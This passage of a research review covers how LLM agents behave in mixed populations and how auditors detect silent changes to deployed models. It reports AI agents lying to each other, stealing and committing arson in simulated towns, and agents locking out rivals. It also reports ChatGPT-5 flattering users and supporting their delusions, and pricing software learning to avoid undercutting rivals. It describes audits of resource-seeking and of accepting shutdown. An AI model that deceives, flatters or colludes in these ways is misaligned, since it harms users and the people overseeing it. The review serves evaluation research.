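| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

Gemini and Grok both had perfect success rates. But Grok's players kept contributing after the pool was full, and Gemini's contributed 2 units a round at every level of risk, including zero, when there was no disaster to prevent. When the risk is above one half, an agent that weighs it would make the same moves as one that always contributes 2. Six copies of either agent would then reach the target exactly, so high-risk games in self-play cannot distinguish the two.

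If five scripted partners never contribute, the group can't reach the target, and if all five always contribute 4, they reach it without the model's help. In both cases the model's best response is to contribute nothing, but no model did so consistently. The models played exactly right in only 186 of the 1,000 games with scripted partners, and in all 186 the right answer was the equal share they tended to contribute anyway.

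Some of the early contributions may have been a reasonable way to find out what the partners would do, but contributions made after the outcome was certain can't be explained that way. Grok contributed an average of 16.2 units after generous partners had already settled the result, and Qwen contributed 8.1. The other three models contributed about 1 unit or less.

The paper's title is too strong if taken literally, because the models did react to their partners. In games with partners who contributed a fixed amount, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok. The level of risk explained almost none of it, though it should have mattered as much as the type of partner.

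The prompt may be partly responsible. It included the instruction that the group "must" reach the target but did not give each player a goal. With a revised prompt in which only the player's own cash mattered, Claude and Gemini contributed almost nothing at zero risk, but both still contributed about 20 units at a 10% risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a low contribution at 10% to an equal share at 90%. The researchers tried this prompt only in self-play, so it is unknown how the models would treat scripted partners under a clear goal.

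### When one player changes

In the mixed games, one model filled between one and five of the six seats. Six copies of Gemini reached the target in every game. When Qwen replaced one copy, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

Qwen usually contributed 2 units in each of nine rounds and then stopped, for a total of 18. Five Gemini players contribute 100 units, so adding one such Qwen player brings the pool to 118, just short of the target. Claude's players tended to contribute slightly more than their share, which was enough to make up for the same newcomer's shortfall. An evaluator who had tested Claude and Gemini only with copies of themselves would have seen success rates of 98% and 100%, and would have had no sign that the Gemini group was more likely to fail when a Qwen player joined.

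Huynh and colleagues then used the measured payoffs to simulate selection under the Fermi rule. The favoured model depended on population size, even though every game had six players. Selection favoured Qwen when the population had six agents, but favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk when it had 30.

The reason is easiest to see with one Qwen newcomer among Gemini agents. Suppose the risk is 90% and games with both models succeed 11 times in 30. The Qwen agent keeps 22 units if the game succeeds and expects 2.2 if it fails, an average of 9.5. A Gemini agent in those games keeps 20 or expects 2, an average of 8.6, but in a game without Qwen it gets the full 20.

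| Population | Chance that a Gemini agent meets the newcomer | Gemini's average | Qwen's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 8.6 | 9.5 |
| 7 | 83% | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| 30 | 17% | 18.0 | 9.5 |

In a population of six, every agent suffers from the failures that Qwen causes, and Qwen suffers least. In a larger population, most Gemini agents avoid these failures, but Qwen agents never do. By this simple calculation, the change between these two patterns happens at seven agents. In the full simulation, which covers every mix of the models, it happens at seven or eight.

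Selection in the population of six also harmed the group. At a 90% risk, players chosen by selection reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% when every model was equally likely. Selection favoured the same models when it was stronger and when the population was larger, but not when it was weak or when one of the models was removed. Each result comes from a single game with ten plays per condition, so the exact figures matter less than the reversal.

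This result need not conflict with the harm that Willis and colleagues found in large groups, because the two studies varied different things. Willis and colleagues enlarged the groups that played together within a fixed population of 512, while Huynh and colleagues drew groups of six from increasingly large populations.

### Longer runs with one model or several

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in simulated towns for 15 days, where they could talk, vote, trade, steal, punch each other and burn buildings. Four towns each had ten agents built on one model, and a fifth mixed all four models. All ten agents survived in the Claude and Gemini towns, three survived in the mixed town, and none survived in the Grok and GPT-5-mini towns. The table shows the share of each model's actions that were thefts, punches or arson.

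| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.04% |

Akkil and colleagues argue that an agent's behaviour depends partly on its neighbours. The tenfold fall for Grok is the best evidence, but it comes from three Grok agents in one mixed town. The two towns were also measured over different periods, because the Grok town died out within four days. For the other models, the changes are too small to interpret. The three Gemini agents in the mixed town ranged from 0.6% to 7.8%, so a one-point change in the average could be due to which agents happened to be there. The researchers ran each town several times and say the broad outcomes were similar, but they report figures from only one run of each.

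The mix of agents may also have affected how often Claude agents lied, though the evidence comes from very few cases. An audit of the Claude town found 18 cases in which agents falsely told others that they had run out of credits. The two Claude agents in the mixed town had no confirmed deceptions, whereas the same rate per agent would have produced three or four.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) shows much larger differences between generations of one company's models. In one experiment, up to 80 agents built a computer game together for 12 hours. Groups of Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes to the shared code but merged few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes while also working on shared files.

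In another test, three agents received conflicting orders to rewrite the same program in different languages. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6, one agent locked out the others or the conflict was never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. When groups of four agents had to pool information that each held privately, Mythos 5 groups chose the right option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models.

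### Replacing a population one agent at a time

Anthropic compared model generations using groups in which every agent ran the same model. The two Moran studies likewise compared a population based entirely on an old model with one based entirely on a new model. Results from such uniform populations cannot show what happens when old and new versions meet, as they do when real users upgrade at different times.

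Suppose agents meet in pairs, and a share s of them run the new version. The average payoff is

s² × NN + 2s(1 − s) × M + (1 − s)² × OO,

where NN is the average payoff when two new agents meet, OO when two old agents meet, and M when an old agent meets a new one. Testing uniform populations measures NN and OO but says nothing about M.

In a simple example, two old agents earn 3 points each, as do two new agents, but a mixed pair earns 1 each because the versions use different conventions. The population average is 3 before and after the upgrade, but 2 halfway through. The first new agent earns only 1 point while nearly everyone else earns 3, so the new version would probably die out if agents copy the version that earns more. It would need more than half the population before it earned more than the old one. A supplier that retires the old model would still force users through the period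 of lower payoffs.

Anthropic's truce results may hide a similar problem. A truce required all three agents to agree, so a single Opus 4.6 agent could prevent a truce with two Mythos 5 agents by continuing to fight. The experiment did not include that combination.

*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) frames the issue as whether a population keeps behaving well as its composition changes. None of the studies in this section answers that for successive versions of one model. Huynh and colleagues come closest by measuring every mix from one seat to five, but they mixed models from different companies. Affonso paired models of different ages in two-player games, with five trials per pairing, but these were separate matches, not a population in the middle of an upgrade.

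An earlier experiment replaced agents gradually but did not change the model. As *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes it, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) kept the better-earning half of the population in each generation and added new agents that received advice from the survivors. Over ten generations, cooperation rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell with GPT-4o, both now obsolete. The design could not separate the effect of selection from any tendency of new agents to drift in one direction whatever advice they received, so *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* adds a comparison group without selection.

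A direct test of an upgrade in the six-player game would start with six old agents and replace them with new ones one at a time, recording each version's payoff and the group's success at all seven stages. At 30 games per stage, that takes 210 games. If the agents keep notes, the evaluator should carry them from one stage to the next, and run fresh groups with the same mixes of old and new agents to see whether memories of earlier stages affect the results.

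## Repeated tests of deployed models as versions change

People who use a company's model over the internet may not know when the company changes the model or the software around it, whereas an experimenter running a simulated population knows when a new model replaces an old one. In a version audit, an evaluator gives a deployed model the same test at intervals to check whether its behaviour has changed. Language models' answers vary even when nobody has changed the models, so the evaluator also needs to run the test at least twice on the same day to measure this variation.

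### Why a difference needs a baseline

Repeating a test on the same day measures the ordinary variation between runs. Suppose a model rates a list of proposals in May and again in June, and its ratings differ by an average of 0.4 points. If two runs on the same day in May also differ by an average of 0.4 points, the difference between May and June is no sign of a change in the model.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and interprets this as a sign of silent changes to the infrastructure. Such a result is easy to misread without knowing how often an unchanged model fails. If the model fails a given test 10% of the time, it will pass on the first day and fail on the second with a probability of 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. With ten such tests, the chance of seeing this at least once is 1 − 0.91¹⁰,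 or 61%.

When percentages are small, an apparent change may be due to chance. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, considers a study in which a model's rate of harmful answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. If the study collected 1,000 answers each time, the number of harmful answers rose from four to nine. The standard error of that difference is about 3.6 answers, so the rise could easily be chance.

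Even a real difference doesn't show that the company retrained its model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists other causes, including new hardware, compressed weights and requests sent to misconfigured servers. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone found the faults. At their peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

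Chauvin and colleagues also offer a cheap way to detect that a model has changed. At the lowest setting of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, most prompts produce the same first word or word fragment every time. On a few prompts, two candidates are almost tied, and the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie. If such a prompt gave each answer half the time in May, an unchanged model would have only a 1 in 512 chance of giving ten identical answers in June.

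The method costs about a thirtieth as much as comparable ones, and suitable prompts were easy to find on most of the 131 services tested. However, it shows only that the output has changed, not whether the change matters. It may also be hard to use on newer models, since Claude models from version 4.7 on reject requests that change the temperature, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page.

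### Two versions of GPT-4 in 2023

The best-known version audit is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. OpenAI offered the two separately, so the researchers knew the model had changed and were testing what effect the change had.

One test asked whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while the older GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The prompt told the models to think step by step, but GPT-4 had stopped doing so, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. When the prompt left out that instruction, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 51.0%, so about three quarters of the original drop came from the missing reasoning.

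The result also depended on the mix of questions. Half of the numbers were composite, but the June version called nearly 99% of all the numbers composite. It classified 99.8% of the composroite numbers correctly and 2.4% of the primes. Testing it only on primes would have suggested that it had lost the ability altogether, while testing it only on composites would have made it look almost perfect.

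A common objection to the study is that some of the drops reflected a new answer format instead of lost ability. This is fair for the programming test, which gave credit only if the raw output ran as code and passed its tests. Both models made more formatting mistakes in June, and a correct program fails this kind of test if it is wrapped in extra text. Format also accounts for part of GPT-3.5's improvement at identifying primes. In March it tended to write "No" first and then reason its way to the correct answer, and these responses still counted as wrong.

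The objection is weaker when the output goes straight to another program, because the format is then part of the task. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript for a task that called for Python, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped its results in extra data. Either error would stop a program that expected the usual output, even if the underlying answer was good.

Chen and colleagues had a rough baseline for comparing versions. Kaplan points out that they measured how often a single version gave a different answer when asked the same question again, and found rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. In a second mathematics test, 67.6% of GPT-4's answers changed between March and June, far more than either rate.

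### Calibrating the test

Kaplan's own method calibrates an audit by first comparing two samples from the same model, which should show no difference. It then tests models that Kaplan has altered by known amounts, to find the smallest change the audit can detect. When an audit finds no change, the method also gives a limit on the size of the change it could have missed. For example, if the measured change is 1 point with a margin of 4, the evaluator can rule out a rise of more than 5 points but not a rise of 3.

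Two of Kaplan's three question sets contain 30 questions each, with every question worded six ways. One set covers whether the model would take on more resources than its task needs, and the other whether it would accept being stopped or modified. A model tends to answer all six wordings alike, so the 180 answers are not independent. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 180 answers contain as much information as 180 / (1 + 5 × 0.5), or about 51, independent ones. An evaluator who treated all 180 as independent would report a margin of error about half as wide as it should be.

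Kaplan then trained two small open models on medical advice, raising the harmful share in steps from none to all. The test detected shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from the models, not from the AI judge that graded them, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would. In a preliminary run covering seven traits, the overall score did not change even though two traits had clearly shifted.

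One model, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before answering. With reasoning on, its answers looked the same as those of a model trained on correct advice until the harmful share of its training data reached 90%. With reasoning off, it got steadily worse as that share rose. Operators often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, so a counterpart could pass an audit and still behave differently in use. Kaplan produced all these changes by training, and the method has not yet been tested on a provider's real update.

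### One model name, two months apart

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger change in behaviour under a single model name. A language model played a user drawn to conspiracy theories, delusions or pseudoscience and held 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT models. Graders counted harmful behaviour, such as flattery and support for delusions, and helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help.

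The model that OpenAI offered to developers as gpt-5-chat-latest showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour in mid-August 2025, and about ten times as much helpful as harmful behaviour in early October. The comparison used 14 opening prompts and an AI grader, and the August conversations came from another project, Spiral-Bench. Neither test was repeated on the same day.

The results for ChatGPT-4o partly make up for this, because it was tested on the same two occasions and behaved about the same both times. If the simulated user or the grading had changed between August and October, ChatGPT-4o's scores would probably have moved too, so a change in ChatGPT-5 is the most likely explanation. OpenAI had not promised to keep ChatGPT-5 fixed, because a model name ending in "latest" is an alias that the provider can point at a newer version.

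Kirgis and colleagues also compared the developer service with the ChatGPT website. They found nearly twice as much harmful behaviour from ChatGPT-4o through the developer service, although OpenAI's documentation presents the "latest" models there as a way to study what website users get. An audit of one may therefore be unreliable for predicting behaviour on the other, even on the same day.

### Thirty days of chatbot ratings

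*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) has the most complete baseline of these studies. From September 13 to October 12, 2026, Vasilyev used public websites to test five chatbot configurations: Gemini Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings, and Mistral's chatbot. Twice a day, each configuration scored the effects of 40 actions by US presidents and 15 hypothetical reforms on a scale from −5 to +5. The table shows the average difference between two scores for the same presidential action.

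| Runs compared | Gemini and Claude | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Same chatbot, same day | 0.27–0.39 | 0.55 |
| Same chatbot, 25 days apart | 0.46–0.62 | About 1.0 |

On the same day, two chatbots' scores differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points, except for the two Opus settings, whose scores differed by 0.38. For Gemini and Claude, waiting almost a month therefore changed a score less than switching to most other chatbots did.

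Much of the remaining drift appeared overnight. For all five chatbots, scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from the same day. Vasilyev doubts that a day's news could have changed views of actions taken months or years earlier, and suspects the order of the items, which was the same in both runs on a given day but changed from day to day. The same-day repeat therefore missed a source of variation present in the later tests. An evaluator who ignored this would have concluded that every chatbot changed every night. Shuffling the items separately for each run would have prevented the problem.

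Three changes stood out from this background:

- Mistral moved the account to a new version of its service on September 27. Comments became three to four times as long, and average confidence in the scores of presidential actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5. On the page itself, the first visible sign was a renamed option.
- Claude Sonnet 5 usually gave January 2026 as the date when its knowledge ended. On six days it gave August 2026, and on those days it wrote longer comments and rated the reforms as less important. On the one day in the middle when it went back to January, the comments also went back to their usual length.
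- Claude Opus 5 gave far more neutral scores on five days between September 15 and 21. Scores of exactly zero, normally at most 2.5% of the total, rose to 8% at one effort setting and 14% at the other. The model described itself as usual throughout, and Vasilyev found no documented cause.

The Opus episode has the weakest statistical support of the three, because Vasilyev chose its five days only after seeing the data. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on September 22, and a comparison of all days before that date with all later days still found significant differences in 11 of 12 measures.

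It also shows that an audit with only two dates can miss a temporary change. Comparing September 19 with September 30 would have found a large change in Opus 5 without revealing that it was temporary, while comparing September 14 with September 30 would have found almost no change.

### An effect that fell to exactly zero

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports that a pinned model version changed. A pinned version is a dated version that users request so that the model will stay the same.

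In Liu's experiment, an agent chose among 11 ways of prompting itself, such as "solve step by step". GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a standard prompt. A win raised the weight of the chosen strategy, making the agent more likely to use it again, and a loss lowered it. Liu wanted to know whether habits learned on text tasks would carry over to tasks about images. If w_V holds the weights after training on image tasks alone, and w_TV the weights after training on text tasks and then image tasks, the effect is

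γ = ‖w_TV − w_V‖ / ‖w_V‖,

which is the distance between the two sets of weights divided by the size of the second. A γ of zero means that the earlier training left no trace.

In May 2026, eight runs with the pinned version gpt-4o-2024-08-06 averaged 1.18, with a range from 0.74 to 1.74. In June, eight runs with the same version all gave exactly zero. Liu calls a silent update "the only plausible explanation".

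Eight runs per batch are enough to show that the batches differ. If the 16 results had been divided between the months at random, the chance of all eight lower ones falling in June would have been 1 in 12,870. But the runs within a batch shared the same code, account and connection, so Liu cannot tell from them which of these had changed. For that question, each month counts as a single observation, and more runs in either month would not have helped.

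An update to GPT-4o probably does not explain the uniform zero. Even if an update had removed GPT-4o's preferences between strategies, γ would not be exactly zero. The agent picks its strategies at random, so even a judge that tossed a coin would leave different weights after each stage of training. Liu's baseline with a random judge ended with clearly unequal weights. We would expect exact zeros if the weights never changed, for example because requests to GPT-4o failed and the program skipped the weight update. Liu stored the June weights, so this is easy to check. If all 11 are still equal, GPT-4o's verdicts never reached the agent.

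Several other details fit a fault in the setup:

- Both batches reached GPT-4o through a proxy, an outside company that passes requests on. The proxy could have failed or supplied a different model.
- On June 27, Liu ran the experiment again on the same pinned version through a different service, and the effect was back, at 0.99 to 1.25. If OpenAI caused the zeros, it must have changed the pinned version and then undone the change within weeks.
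- Liu describes this later run in one place as a completed test of the official service, but states in another that no such test took place.
- In a separate test with GPT-4o, the weights stayed equal and accuracy was zero. Liu excluded that result as a "data artifact".
- In *Multimodal Evaluator Preference Collapse* (2026), an earlier paper on the same measure, an experiment with another judge stopped early because the account had fallen into arrears. Two of its seven completed runs showed no effect.

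A fault in the program or the proxy is therefore more likely than a silent update, although the published evidence cannot rule out an update. Liu could have narrowed down the cause cheaply by saving GPT-4o's raw replies, sending the same requests directly to OpenAI on the same day, and running a second model through the same proxy. Liu could also have asked GPT-4o to choose between a good answer and gibberish, a simple version of Kaplan's known changes. Failing that test would have shown that the judge was not working, though not why.

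### What pinning secures, and for how long

Pinning protects against one kind of change, a planned switch to a newer version under the same name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined how nine AI companies handle these switches. All nine offer names with a version or date, but only five document names that customers can pin, and only two publish a list of the versions their aliases currently point to. DeepSeek has kept the name deepseek-chat since May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times. The agent in Liu's experiment ran on deepseek-chat, so only the judge was pinned.

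Even when an evaluator pins a model version, the company can change the hidden instructions that accompany each request, the filters that block some answers, or the way it distributes requests between servers. None of the nine companies publishes enough information for an outsider to confirm that the model answering requests is the one in its safety reports. Six of the nine also have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or competing uses in ways that could discourage independent tests. An evaluator can avoid these problems by downloading an open-weights model and running it herself, but this tests only her own copy, not the service other people use.

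Pinned versions also disappear. The table shows how long some have lasted, counting from the date in the name.

| Version | Date in name | Retirement | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | February 29, 2024 | January 5, 2026 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 14 |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 16 |
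| GPT-4o | August 6, 2024 | January 14, 2027 | 29 |

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. OpenAI promises six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised variants and sometimes only two weeks for previews, though it gave three months for GPT-4o. The retirement date can also depend on how people access the model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but left it available to developers (OpenAI, 2026).

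Preview models are especially hard to study because they can change during the research. During *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), a study of whether models would try to persuade people to do harmful things, Google replaced its Gemini 2.5 Pro model twice. On some topics, including physical violence, the final version made such attempts about 50 percentage points less often. Leaderboards also change quickly. Android Developers' *Changelog* (2026) for a ranking of coding models shows that GPT-5.3-Codex was added in April and archived in June.

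Anthropic acknowledges that when a model is retired, researchers lose access to it "for ongoing and comparative studies". It has promised to preserve the weights of retired models and hopes to make them available again someday. Retirements affect several of the studies above. The GPT-5 version that graded the conversations for Kirgis and colleagues shuts down on December 11, 2026, after which nobody outside OpenAI can grade new conversations with it. The GPT-4o version in Liu's study shuts down in January 2027.

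An evaluator can save a retired model's answers and have a new judge grade them later. This is less useful for agents that interact, because saved conversations don't show how an old version would respond to a new counterpart. To find that out, the evaluator has to run the two together while both are available.

### When an agent's tools change

An agent's owner can keep its model at a fixed version but usually can't do the same for the services the agent relies on. Many agents reach outside tools through MCP servers, which are programs that provide tools using a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined the version histories of 515 MCP servers. Between the first version and the latest, developers had altered 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. In a separate group of online servers, the share that worked fell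 from 72.7% to 52.0% in 12 weeks.

The researchers built 201 tasks around 123 servers to measure the effect on agents. Claude Opus 4.5 then revised the servers' code one change at a time, with instructions to keep everything that had worked before. An AI judge scored each agent's work from 1 to 10.

| Model | Original servers | After 3 rounds of changes | After 5 rounds | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
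| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | +2.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 3.38 | 3.21 | 3.41 | +0.9% |

The first three models scored almost the same on the original servers, so a snapshot evaluation would have given no reason to choose Opus. The weaker models' scores rose or fell by 0.1 or 0.2 points, which gives a rough idea of ordinary variation, and falls of a full point are well outside that range.

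Adding new tools lowered scores the most, by 0.96 points, followed by rewriting tool descriptions, which lowered them by 0.81. Removing tools made little difference. In one task, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. At first it asked for all trains between the two cities and got a perfect score. After a new description mentioned station codes, it looked up only one station in each city, although the old request would still have worked. It missed the trains from the other stations and scored 5.

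In a test with real version histories from 50 servers, however, the newer versions were easier for agents. GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 with the current versions and 6.63 with older ones, and both Claude models also did worse with the older ones. Liu and colleagues nonetheless treat this as confirmation that changing tools hurts agents. One explanation that fits both this result and the earlier one is that the tasks suit the versions on which the researchers designed and screened them, so a move to older or newer versions lowers the score. If so, the 14% falls measure how closely a result depends on the version used in the test, not how much a typical update harms an agent.

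Giving GPT-5.4 a memory raised its score on the most heavily changed servers from 6.24 to 6.71, recovering about half of what it had lost. The researchers didn't report the same comparison on the original servers, so the memory may have improved the agent's performance in general, whether or not the servers had changed.

### Better updates that break expectations

People also build up expectations about the systems they work with. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor whose AI system predicts which patients will return to hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned to trust its predictions for elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98%, but all the remaining errors are in predictions for these patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she may make worse decisions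 than she did before the update.

Bansal and colleagues measure this risk with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right).

They tested the idea in an online game that has little in common with today's language models. Paid participants judged 150 objects with an AI adviser that was right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Participants could also pay for a guaranteed correct answer and break even. The adviser's mistakes followed a pattern, such as always being wrong about blue squares, so participants could learn when to trust it. After 75 objects, its accuracy rose to 85%.

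Suppose a participant has learned the pattern perfectly and keeps following it after the update. In the incompatible case below, all the adviser's new mistakes are on objects where she trusts it.

| | Accepts correct advice | Accepts wrong advice | Earnings per object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80% | 0% | 3.2 cents |
| After a compatible update | 80% | 0% | 3.2 cents |
| After an incompatible update | 65% | 15% | 0.2 cents |

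The incompatible update has a compatibility score of 65/80, or 0.81. Once she has learned the new pattern, she earns 3.4 cents per object after either update. In the experiment, participants earned less than they would have with no update when their adviser received an incompatible update, and more when it received a compatible one.

Whether an incompatible update helps users depends heavily on how long they use the new version. In this example, with 75 objects remaining, the participant has to learn the new pattern within the first four for the update to leave her better off. If 1,000 objects remained, she could take 62. The experiment shows that an incompatible update can leave users worse off in the short run, but someone who keeps the system for years may still benefit overall.

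Ordinary training does little to prevent such updates. When Bansal and colleagues retrained a simple model that predicts deaths in hospital on 25 times as much data, it became more accurate overall, but its compatibility score was only 0.40. They raised compatibility by penalising new mistakes more heavily during training, and the first gains reduced accuracy only slightly. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extended this method by adjusting the penalty for each user.

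The same score works for agents, since an evaluator can count the tasks that the old version completed and the new one does not. The score also needs a baseline from repeated runs of the same version. If a model completes each task 90% of the time at random, two runs of the same version will have a compatibility score of about 0.90, so a new version that scores 0.88 against the old one has broken very little.

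## Observations of agents in use over months and years

Researchers who observe agents in ordinary use can track for months or years how a deployed model's rivals, partners and customers adjust after it changes. A version audit can show the change but not these adjustments, which may take longer than any experiment. However, the researchers rarely choose who uses which agent, and sometimes they have to guess which agent a person is using.

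### Petrol stations that began to use pricing software

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a government office. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) used the price records of 16,027 stations from 2016 to 2018 to study what happened when stations let software set their prices. The software predates today's language models, so the results are historical, but this was the first study of widespread adoption of such software in a real market.

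Nobody had published a list of the stations that used the software. A trade magazine reported that it had become available in Germany in the summer of 2017, and its makers promised fast, frequent reactions to the market. Assad and colleagues therefore looked for sudden changes in three habits:

- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how large the changes were on average
- how long it took to react when a rival changed its price.

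For each station and habit, Assad and colleagues ran a statistical test on every week as a possible turning point and picked the week with the sharpest break. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of its three breaks fell within four weeks of each other. This gave 3,323 adopters, about a fifth of all stations. More than half of the adopters changed in the spring or summer of 2017. After a break in the first habit, stations went from an average of six price changes a day to nine. After a break in the third, they reacted to rivals in 54 minutes instead of 64.

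Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a good manager might both buy the software and earn more for other reasons. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. A brand's head office can make adoption cheaper through training and subsidies, and one station's circumstances are unlikely to influence its decision to do so.

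By this method, adoption raised a station's margin (its price minus taxes and the wholesale cost) by 0.8 cents a litre, or about 9%. Stations with a competitor in their postcode gained 0.9 cents (95% margin of error about 0.4), and stations without one gained 0.3 cents (margin of error about 1.0). Assad and colleagues conclude that the software raised margins by weakening competition, not just by forecasting demand better, but these two estimates are too close, given their margins of error, to establish that.

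Postcodes with exactly two stations give stronger evidence. The average margin rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or 38%, when both stations adopted, but did not change significantly when only one did.

### A rise that took a year

Assad and colleagues also estimated the effect of joint adoption separately by how long ago the second station adopted. The table shows changes relative to postcodes where neither station had adopted, with rough 95% margins of error.

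| Time since both adopted | Margin, cents per litre | Chance of matching a rival's price cut within five minutes | Days on which the usually dearer station was cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | +0.6 ± 0.8 | +6 ± 5 points | −3 ± 5 points |
| 7 to 12 months | +1.2 ± 1.2 | +8 ± 6 points | −6 ± 5 points |
| Over 12 months | +3.9 ± 3.5 | +23 ± 20 points | −21 ± 20 points |

An evaluator who stopped after six months would have found no significant rise in margins, but after a year the estimated rise was worth almost €2 on a 50-litre tank. A trial with only one adopting station per postcode would probably have missed the effect, however long it ran.

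One early sign was visible within six months, when stations were already matching more of each other's price cuts. Quick matching can weaken competition, because a station gains little from a cut that its rival copies within five minutes, but it can easily be mistaken for fierce competition.

The length of the delay is less certain than the table suggests. Only about 100 postcodes ended up with two adopters, and only those where both had adopted by the end of 2017 had more than a year of data. The last margin estimate is 3.3 cents higher than the first, with a margin of error of about 3.6 cents if the two estimates are independent. Some of the rise may also reflect which postcodes adopted early. The last figure on undercutting cannot be exactly right, since the usually more expensive station was cheaper on only about 10% of days to begin with, but its margin of error includes possible values.

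Assad and colleagues think that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other, and point out that Q-learning programs in simulations also needed about a year's worth of price changes. This is plausible, but nobody outside the companies knew which algorithms the stations used. The most detailed description available, from the Danish company a2i Systems, does not mention experimenting with prices. Station owners may have learned too, although one supplier said that 80% to 90% of them did not change the software's default operation.

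### Doubts about who adopted

It isn't clear who supplied the software. The trade magazine named a2i, and Harrington (2024), an economist who studies collusion, writes that German stations widely adopted a2i's program. But a2i told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active in Germany.

Labelling errors could bias the result in either direction. A station that adopted the software before 2016 would show no break, so it would count as a non-adopter and make the software's effect look smaller. A station might also wrongly count as an adopter because it changed its habits in response to a neighbour's new software. This seems to have been rare, since only one station ever received the label in 390 of the two-station postcodes. In about 30 postcodes both stations received it in the same month, and leaving those out did not change the results.

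A change of policy at a brand's head office is harder to rule out, because price records alone can't show whether stations adopted new software or followed new orders. If head office told its stations to change prices more often and stop undercutting, many of them would show breaks at about the same time, and the share of "adopters" in the brand would rise. The correction for good managers would not help, because it relies on the same inferred labels.

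The final version, by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), extended the main result to postcodes with three stations, where margins again rose only if all three adopted. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, explain that this version dropped the size of price changes and added two other habits, how strongly a station's prices responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. The rise where every station adopted was still almost 40%, which makes it less likely that the finding depended on one choice of habits. The average effect of adoption was less stable, changing from 9% to about 15%.

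Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to record which pricing software firms use. Without that record, nobody can tell whether margins rose because rivals bought the same program, which might coordinate their prices, or because different programs learned not to undercut each other.

Online sellers who started using repricing tools at first cut their prices by 17%, and market prices fell by about 10%, according to *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*. Software companies then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a price to encourage competitors to follow. These strategies pushed prices back up. An early test would have found a benefit for buyers that the later strategies partly undid.

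### The AI Village

In April 2025 AI Digest, a group that tracks what AI can do, began a public project called the AI Village. Each agent has its own computer and Google account, and all the agents share a group chat. Every few weeks the organisers set a new goal, such as running a shop or organising an event. The organisers add and remove the agents themselves, so they know when these changes happen, whereas Assad and colleagues had to infer when the agents in their market changed. Unlike the agents in Emergence World's towns, those in the Village have access to the real internet, so they also deal with people outside.

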